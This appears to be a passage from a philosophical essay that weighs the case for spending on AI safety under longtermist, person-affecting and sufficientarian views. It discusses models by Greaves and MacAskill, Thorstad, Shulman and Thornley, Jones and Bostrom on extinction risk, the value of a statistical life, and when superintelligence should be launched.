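With 10¹⁴ expected future people, bed nets are far more cost-effective than asteroid detection and slightly more cost-effective than pandemic preparedness, but AI safety is still 4,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets. On these assumptions, AI safety would match bed nets with only 25 billion expected future people, about three times the number alive today. The case for spending on AI safety therefore depends far more on whether $1 billion really removes 1% of the risk than on whether future people will fill galaxies.

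Greaves and MacAskill describe a pessimist who puts the risk from AI at 0.001% and thinks that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. With 10¹⁴ future people, AI safety spending would then save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets save. They call this combination of views unreasonable. The pessimist's risk estimate does look too low, but the estimate of what $1 billion would achieve is harder to dismiss, because research programmes can fail completely and some safety work could backfire. Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate also applies to a field in which the only major foundation with a key focus on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it, and a billion dollars achieves less once others have funded the best projects.

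AI is a better example than asteroids in one respect, because it could also bring a permanent tyranny, and preventing that would improve the lives of a large population that will exist either way. Mogensen shows that even someone who cares only about average welfare can give the future priority in such a case. Suppose that a trillion people will ever live, a tenth of them already born, each with a lifetime welfare of 10. A chance of slightly more than one in ten million of making all future lives 1% better would raise the expected average more than curing a thousand living people of an illness that would reduce their welfare to 0.

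### From the best option to a duty

This shows at most that investing in the far future is the best option. To conclude that a society ought to choose it, Greaves and MacAskill rely on what Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, the choice would violate no serious moral constraint (such as the ban on torture), and people would lose only comparatively minor freedoms to pursue their own interests. Greaves and MacAskill think that today's most important decisions meet these conditions.

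The main illustration of the principle is war. In peacetime people may enjoy luxuries, live with their families and avoid serious risks to their lives, but in a war they might have to give up all of these. The principle is modest in one respect, since it allows that some acts are wrong however much good they would do.

Unruh rejects the principle because she thinks the duty to help others is limited from the start and leaves people free to choose whom they help. Richard Chappell, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, replies with the example of a drowning stranger whom someone could save by pressing a button that sends a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent to refuse to press it because one's personal cause is music. This is convincing when helping requires no sacrifice, but AI safety does require some, so a defender of a limited duty can agree about the button and still object to a large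 tax.

Chappell also thinks philosophers worry too much about duty. A good person wants to know what there is most reason to do, which may be more than the minimum morality demands. Sufficientarians can agree if their limit applies to justice but not to reasons of benevolence.

Mogensen gives two reasons to doubt the step from value to duty. First, adding up small benefits may be the right way to rank outcomes without being the right way to decide what people owe one another. This objection needs separate treatment. Second, actions that shape the far future also change who will live in it (the non-identity problem). Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also changes who is born, yet governments clearly ought to act on climate change. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks non-identity removes every obligation to future people, but it leaves open how large the obligation is.

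### Where does the sacrifice end?

The Stakes Principle applies only where the sacrifice is comparatively minor. But when the benefit is astronomical, almost any sacrifice is minor by comparison, so the condition limits very little unless it sets an absolute maximum on the sacrifice.

Economists met this problem long before philosophers did. Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 pioneered the study of how much a society should save for the future, conceded that the answer was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". Mogensen illustrates this with a simple model in which every generation is the same size and saves part of its output for the next. The best share to save is approximately

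(return on savings − probability of extinction) ÷ (γ × return on savings),

where γ, the elasticity of marginal utility, is a number that says how fast extra consumption loses its value. With a return of 4%, a 0.1% probability of extinction per period and γ = 1, people should save 97.5% of everything they produce. The model leaves out technological progress, which would reduce the figure. A more realistic model by the economist James Mirrlees still implied saving up to half of net income.

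A higher γ also reduces the figure, to about 49% at γ = 2, but it greatly increases what the rich owe the poor today. Mogensen points out that at γ = 2, a person who consumes $36,000 a year may have to give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1% fall in the consumption of someone who lives on $360.

Another remedy is to let people give extra weight to their own interests, but Mogensen argues that the weight would have to be absurdly large. If a billion people live at any one time for the next billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives, and lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If a person may refuse to die for this, they must be allowed to count their own life over 100 million times as heavily as a stranger's. They would then also be permitted to refuse a one-in-a-million risk of death to save a hundred strangers for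 certain. Cycling 35 miles carries about that risk, by Greaves and MacAskill's figures, and surely anyone ought to do that to save a hundred people.

Mogensen's account is sympathetic, since he finds total utilitarianism the most plausible standard theory of population. He prefers Parfit's response, which denies that people must always do what is best and directly limits the sacrifices that morality can require for future generations. Sufficientarians claim to have such a limit. Aggregative longtermists can accept one too, but they have to justify it by something other than total welfare.

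The burden might also fall on the wrong people. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that a utilitarian concerned with long-run growth may have reason to move money from the poor to the rich, since the rich earn higher returns on it. Mogensen notes many doubts about this, including evidence that inequality slows growth. A sufficientarian would object to the suggestion even if the economics were right.

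Greaves and MacAskill themselves ask whether society might have to devote most of its resources to the far future. They add nothing to the existing replies to this worry, but they think that even if there is an absolute cap on sacrifice, society today is nowhere near it. That is probably true of rich countries, and it supports spending more now, but it doesn't indicate when to stop.

### Limits that longtermists accept

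The claim about duty covers only the most important decisions, as Wilkinson points out in *How to neglect the long term*. For Greaves and MacAskill, these include how a society or a philanthropist spends money that could go to any cause, and which career a person chooses. They leave open whether the far future also matters most when a couple decides whether to have a child, or when a ministry divides a budget within one policy area. They also deny that the long-term good would justify atrocities.

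Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism. These arguments concern a small number of choices and a few risks that few people are currently working on. A more expansive longtermism, on which society should devote a much larger share of its effort to the far future, needs further support. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

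Small probabilities may impose another limit. Suppose that one option saves a thousand people for certain, while another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The second saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but if we choose it, the thousand die and almost certainly no one is saved. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They tentatively stick with expected value because the alternatives have strange results too. A theory that avoids such gambles must at some point refuse to accept a tiny reduction in the probability of winning a prize in exchange for an arbitrarily large increase in its size.

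They also note that a society can lower the risk by more than an individual can. By their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and people wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks. At the same rate, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion. A government could therefore have good reason to fund AI safety even if private donors can reasonably ignore probabilities as small as theirs.

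### If the danger never passes

Expected populations of this size depend on humanity probably lasting for a very long time if it survives the coming century. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad attacks this assumption while accepting that we should maximize expected value and add up welfare. Thorstad argues against believing, as many do, both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

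Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the probability of extinction in each century. In the simplest model neither ever changes. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and cannot affect later risks. The probability of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth this century plus everything that follows, or v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

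fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. Halving the 20% risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the civilisation it saves will probably die out soon anyway. Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than one century.

With ten billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20%, survival leads to 50 billion expected lives, so the one-in-a-billion cut in the earlier example saves 50 expected lives instead of a million. Even 10¹⁴ expected lives would require a constant risk of about 0.01% per century at that population, a tenth of the risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI alone this century. So their argument already depends on the risk falling or the population growing.

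Growth in value alone may not be enough to justify large investment. If value grows linearly, so the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the gain becomes fv/r. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is then worth half as much as the present century. With quadratic growth it is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century, and it reaches astronomical levels only if the risk is already much lower. Reducing every future century's risk by a tenth also adds little. At 20% risk, if every century has equal value, the gain is five-ninths of a century's value.

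Reducing risk is worth much more if the danger soon passes, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Civilisation can then expect about 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one, so cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% gains 20 centuries in expectation. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before it falls, the same cut gains only about 2.8. The longtermist case therefore needs a short period of danger followed by a very long period of safety, and Thorstad finds the evidence for this weak. Longtermists can hope that AI might provide both, since a well-designed superintelligence could perhaps protect civilisation for as long as a hostile one could suppress it, but nobody has built such a system.

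Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, and on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate it is. If AI were the only risk and $1 billion removed 1% of it, the gain would be 1% of a century, or 100 million lives. That is ten lives per $100, 400 times as many as the same amount spent on bed nets would save. Under the model, removing a tenth of the risk gains a tenth of a century, so aggregative longtermists should not give up more than a tenth of a century's welfare to achieve it.

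Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that such models may be wrong. Given how little anyone knows about the future, even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes can be enough to make a tiny reduction in risk valuable. Someone who is 99% confident in the constant 20% risk, and gives the remaining 1% to a future with 10¹⁵ expected lives, should still value a one-in-a-billion cut in risk at about 10,000 lives. Wilkinson also finds an earlier reply by Chappell to Thorstad persuasive. Chappell's argument is correct about expected value, but nearly all the value comes from a future that one thinks very unlikely, so it will not reassure anyone who was already uneasy about gambling on small probabilities.

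### Futures that are neither excellent nor worthless

Longtermists also disagree about what the money should buy. Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the far future matters enormously but rejects Maxipok.

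Maxipok makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either excellent or almost worthless, so that avoiding the worthless ones is all anyone can usefully do. If many futures lie in between, following it can lead to bad choices. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only avoiding the catastrophe matters. A permanent world authority set up to control dangerous AI could also make the future less valuable in this way.

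Bostrom argues in defence that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible one. This seems too hopeful, because a dictator with permanent power could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out.

A more interesting defence rests on the assumption that value has an upper limit. A free, peaceful society of a hundred billion very happy people already seems close to as good as the world could be, and hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. But there does not seem to be a similar limit on how bad suffering can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. Bad futures could then differ hugely in value, and making one less bad could matter as much as preventing extinction.

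Some longtermists may reply that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so any future that misses it is nearly worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open whether this is true. Even if it is, different groups may control different parts of space. The value of the future would then depend on how much each group controls, so small changes in the balance of power could matter a great deal.

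Defenders of Maxipok can still argue that such changes will fade over millions of years, whereas extinction is permanent. That argument is less convincing if AI allows people this century to lock in institutions and values indefinitely. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore recommends spreading power over advanced AI among several countries and companies, and perhaps delaying its development so that people have more time to deliberate. On this view, a slowdown could be worthwhile even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

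## The case from the interests of people alive now

People who give no weight to the far future still have a reason to fear an AI catastrophe, because it could kill them. Governments already spend a great deal to keep their citizens alive, for example on crash barriers and clean air. Several authors therefore leave future generations out of the calculation and ask what the safety of existing people is worth. Their estimates are large, which makes the position attractive to people who are uneasy about betting on speculative benefits in the far future. But counting only existing people can also favour building superintelligence sooner.

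### What governments pay to prevent a death

Most safety rules save people whom nobody can identify in advance, so governments need a price for small reductions in risk. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million, and eliminating the risk would prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. The name is misleading, because the figure is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk, and hardly anyone would accept that sum in exchange for certain death.

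Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They can also look at what people do, such as buying smoke alarms or demanding higher wages to service nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation put the value at $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

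### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply this standard tool to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

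They propose a package of measures against all three dangers. It would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 points. For 330 million Americans, that gives

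0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 expected lives saved.

At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit comes later than the cost, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year for ten years:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the rest to people born during the decade. The first group's share is worth $517 billion, which is enough to justify the cost of the package even if we count no one else's benefits.

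These figures are deliberately cautious. They are based on the lowest value of a statistical life in the official range, the highest discount rate that American regulators use, and the assumption that the government pays everything at the start. Shulman and Thornley actually expect a cut of 0.5 points. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

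The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it is low compared with a risk of 1.85%, but the estimate is still a judgement rather than a measurement. On the cautious figures, the package fails the test for people alive today if the true cut is below 0.08 points. On the figures they prefer, a cut of 0.03 points would be enough for Americans as a whole.

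Shulman and Thornley list costs of about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion, or 3%. Nearly all the rest pays for defences against pandemics, including a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Those defences have independent support from one estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the annual risk of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost annually.

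The AI spending therefore needs its own justification. By the cautious method, $10 billion is worth spending for Americans alive today if it lowers the risk of catastrophe this decade by about one in 50,000. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. At that rate, $10 billion would lower it by one in 10,000, five times what is needed, although they were considering catastrophes over a whole century. The AI spending therefore looks worthwhile, but it is also very small, at about $3 per American per year. The argument shows that some AI safety spending is easily worth its cost, but it does not by itself support spending on the scale longtermists might want.

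### Why longtermists might settle for less

Shulman and Thornley think this restraint is an advantage. A government that considered the absence of future generations an overwhelming loss would spend more than $400 billion. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It might build colonies deep underground, whose permanent residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending that hardly affects existential risk, such as Social Security, many kinds of medical care, and parks. Most citizens would stop supporting such a government, so the longtermist argument would justify policies that a democracy can't accept.

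They also argue that longtermists would give up little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The projects that reduce existential risk most effectively already pass a cost-benefit test, and each further project achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen will start an outbreak, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak will become an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Halving one of these chances lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

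A quarter of a percentage point of risk is large to someone who expects 10¹⁵ future people and so values a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk at a million lives. Shulman and Thornley have given longtermists a good political reason to ask for less, but they have not shown that less would be enough under longtermism as a theory of value.

The remaining proposal is to count what citizens would willingly pay to benefit the future. If Americans would each give $5 a year on average, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could keep civilisation going. This partly answers the worry about taxing people for the sake of benevolence, because the government would spend no more than the public as a whole would give. Some individuals would still pay for a cause they reject, as happens with most public spending.

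### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones gives a much larger estimate for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over one or two decades, that would be 5% to 10% of income each year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

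Jones then builds a model in which a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending on risk reduction x. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or does not. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u(c) is the welfare from consuming now, V is the welfare of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending has the right level when the last dollar does equal good in either use:

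u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the welfare lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the resulting fall in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of the life that the person stands to lose. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of annual consumption. With $10 million per life and consumption of $56,000 a year, it is about 180. Jones takes a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which is meant to be low, and gets

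0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

So spending 1.8% of GDP on AI safety could be justified, with nothing added for future generations.

The full model's baseline case assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending and that money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The danger arrives after ten years, and γ, the elasticity of marginal utility, is 2. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

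| Assumption | Best spending per year (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

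In the last row, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of a typical American, who is about 40. This is a very modest concern for the future by longtermist standards, but it nearly doubles the best level of spending.

The best level of safety spending is zero when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. By Jones's approximate test, this is the case when the product of three numbers is below 1: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall below 1 if spending were five times less effective, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

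To allow for uncertainty, Jones runs ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

These figures come from the March 2025 working paper. The main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, is unchanged in the abstract of the version in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2026). Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, also reports an average slightly above 8% and an optimal level of zero in about a third of the runs. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, roughly 300 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI.

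### Does the model count the whole cost?

The baseline result fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 per person if income is the $56,000 a year that Jones uses for consumption. This spending cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

The problem seems to be that the working paper's equation subtracts the welfare lost in only one year, although Jones lets ten years of spending reduce the risk and measures the value of life in years of consumption. If the equation subtracted all ten years of losses, the benefit of spending relative to its cost would be ten times smaller. The 3 in the test above would become 0.3, and the best policy in the baseline case would be to spend nothing. The rough figure of 1.8% would become 0.18% for a ten-year period.

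This correction raises the risk needed to justify large spending, but it doesn't remove the case for it. In the formula, making the benefit ten times smaller has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. With the correction, the formula therefore supports spending 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%, and 8.3% if it is 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates and Jones's other assumptions can still defend spending on this scale for the sake of people alive today.

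With the correction, spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk reaches a little over 2%. At a 1% risk, the best level of spending is therefore nothing if only people alive now count, but about 5% of GDP if one future generation counts too. So when the risk is low, the answer depends heavily on whether future people count, a question this approach was meant to avoid.

### Effectiveness and the price of life

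All of these results also depend on how much spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. The simulations treat the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99%. This range reflects ignorance, and averaging over it adds no evidence. The model also assumes that spending never increases the risk, but some research could make AI systems more capable as well as safer, and a sudden increase in funding could go to poor projects. Shulman and Thornley could find uses for only about $1 billion a year, and it is far from obvious what the other $309 billion would buy.

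Slowing AI development might be one answer. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research, which would also discourage some AI development. But the model treats the cost of safety as lost consumption, whereas the main harm from a slowdown may be delayed medicines and growth.

The value of a statistical life is also difficult to apply to large risks, because economists infer it from very small ones. A person who pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk would, at the same rate, have to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk and $1 million to avoid a 10% risk. Most people could not raise that much, and losing each further dollar would hurt them more as they gave up more of their income. Shulman and Thornley avoid most of this problem, since their package changes each American's risk by only about five in 10,000. Jones accounts for much larger sacrifices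 by letting marginal utility rise as consumption falls.

In other ways, the usual figure may be too low for a catastrophe. Workers who accept dangerous jobs expect their children to outlive them, but a catastrophe could kill the children too. Shulman and Thornley note that official bodies in the United States and Britain have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths in accidents, since cancer is usually a worse way to die. They think the same applies to deaths in a nuclear winter.

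Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, which is the more serious problem for a sufficientarian. If a life is worth 180 times annual consumption, the life of someone who consumes $1,000 a year is worth $180,000, and an average American's is worth 56 times as much. Few people would defend that as an account of what lives are worth. Shulman and Thornley count only Americans, so they do not rely on it, but they leave out about 96% of the people the package would protect.

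If everyone counts equally, cutting the risk of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is far less than the American government will pay to save an American, but 20 times the $4,000 it costs to save a life with bed nets. Even if the package cut the risk by 0.5 points, it would cost four times as much per life as bed nets. Bed nets could not absorb $400 billion, so this is no reason to reject the package. But the package could pass a national cost-benefit test without being the best thing a rich country could do for people alive now, many of whom lack enough.

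### Why the living might want AI sooner

Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safe, as do Shulman and Thornley, but they set aside when it should arrive. Other work, including an earlier paper by Jones and a study by Growiec and Prettner, weighs the risk of extinction against faster growth, and the results depend heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. For people alive now, the largest benefit of advanced AI may be longer life. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, already lists this as a reason to develop AI quickly.

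In the 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom compares AI development to a risky operation on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will die fairly soon if medicine does not improve. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development sometimes use.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

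(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The limit also falls quickly if people care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year and with no improvement in quality of life, Bostrom's formula gives about 44%. At the 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley use for their cautious estimate, it gives about 26%, which is still an alarmingly high risk.

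Nobody has to choose between now and never, and the more useful models let people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the risk starts high enough to make waiting worthwhile, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

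(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die during that year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. If it removes half each year, waiting is worth more, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 3%. Bostrom calculates the following delays, without discounting.

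| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves nothing, and it need not last long if the work is very fast. The best delay is therefore longest when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate or slow. Discounting can make it much longer. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be modest is therefore much less secure for people who expect safety research to progress slowly.

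Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the system becomes available in five years, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and then more slowly still. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause before launch lasts about nine months. If people can also speed up development, it is best to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would then come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed, and it is only attractive if safety work does speed up as expected.

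A badly designed pause could also make things worse. Bostrom worries that development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes, that enforcing a worldwide pause could encourage a more totalitarian government, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. The design of a slowdown therefore matters as well as its length. Bostrom does not claim that the models are enough to decide policy.

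### Who gains from speed?

The best launch date varies from person to person. An 85-year-old may die during a five-year delay that would matter little to a healthy 20-year-old. People who are poor or ill have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain if AI improves their lives. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, which challenges the assumption that concern for them always supports caution.

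The best launch date is significantly later on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that it is bad to die before about 70 but that living much longer is not significantly better. This threshold view is close to sufficientarianism about length of life, and it resembles Crisp's suggestion that eighty good years would be enough for anyone. The date is later because the view removes most of the benefit of living for 1,400 years, while a young person could still lose decades in a catastrophe.

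Bostrom rejects the full cup view because superintelligence might remove the things that usually make old age unattractive now, such as illness and loneliness. Even under present conditions, old people want to keep living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life after 80 has value. Sufficientarians can accept this and still say that a young person's claim to reach 70 is stronger than an old person's claim to reach 1,400, and this is enough to justify waiting longer.

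Another problem is how these models add up years of life. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the simplest model, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people but gave the survivors 1,400 years each would then count as an improvement, because the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Most people would call that mass murder, and Bostrom does not recommend it. One of the later models also gives less weight to extra years in lives that are already long. But leaving out future generations does not avoid the problems of aggregation, since enormous benefits to a few living people can still outweigh the deaths of all the others.

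Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, and people who had seriously considered the offer might answer differently. Still, if we argue from people's interests, we should give some weight to what they want, as we do when we use the value of a statistical life. Häggström also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Shulman and Thornley reject extreme longtermist policies because voters would not accept them. By the same standard, a government could not impose a one-in-five risk of death on its citizens merely because doing so would raise their life expectancy.

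Even on Bostrom's assumptions, wanting superintelligence soon is a reason to spend more on safety. Suppose the initial risk of catastrophe is 20%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best policy is to delay superintelligence by eight months and accept a 19% risk. If more money could raise that rate to 50%, the best policy would be to delay by 2.6 years and accept a risk of about 3%. By Bostrom's formula, this would add about 150 years to each person's life expectancy. If more money could in fact speed up safety work this much, people who hope to live for centuries should be willing to pay a great deal for it.

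### Barnett on delay

A longtermist who defends long delays might reply that existing people are the wrong people to count. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) doubts that this reply works for AI. Barnett considers three moral perspectives, argues that only one clearly favours a significant delay to align AI with human values, and finds that one uncompelling.

AI systems that took over might build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none behind. Greaves points out that if those systems were sentient, this outcome need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. People alive now have an obvious reason to fear such a takeover, but they also stand to lose from delaying AI. A special concern for the survival of the human species, by contrast, would clearly justify a long delay.

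This is a good objection to longtermists who equate human extinction with the loss of all future value, but a weaker argument against delay. AI systems might not be conscious, or might care about things that do little for anyone's welfare. If there is a substantial chance of that, and no equal chance that they would do much better than humans, a takeover would still waste an enormous amount of expected value. Existing people also do not always gain from speed. By Bostrom's own calculations, they do better to wait for years when the initial risk is high and safety research is making steady progress.

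## Whether a duty to secure enough caps sacrifice or enlarges it

Sufficientarianism looks like the cheapest of the three positions on AI risk. The reasoning behind that impression goes like this:

1. The living owe future people enough, and nothing more.
2. Economic growth will probably give future people more than enough.
3. So the living have to give up very little for them.

The problem is the word "probably". Suppose there is a 99% chance that people a century from now will be far richer than anyone is today, and a 1% chance that nearly all of them will live in poverty under a permanent AI-enabled tyranny. Premise 2 is then true, and the average future income is high. But a high average does not help people living under the tyranny, whom a duty to prevent deprivation is meant to protect. Faster growth may not help them either, since much of it could come from the same technology that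 creates the danger.

Premise 1 limits what future people can claim, but not what it costs to provide it. Parents who owe their child only decent health may still have to sell their house if the child needs a rare treatment. Under Schuppert's standard, the living should make it extremely likely that future people can meet their needs, which could be expensive if the risk is 1%. The cost depends on how heavily a shortfall weighs against the comforts of people who already have enough.

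### Lexical priority under risk

Lexical priority works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Strong sufficientarians give preventing deprivation this kind of priority over increasing comfort, which is clear enough when outcomes are certain. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what such a view implies when an option only might lead to the worse kind of outcome, and finds three possible answers.

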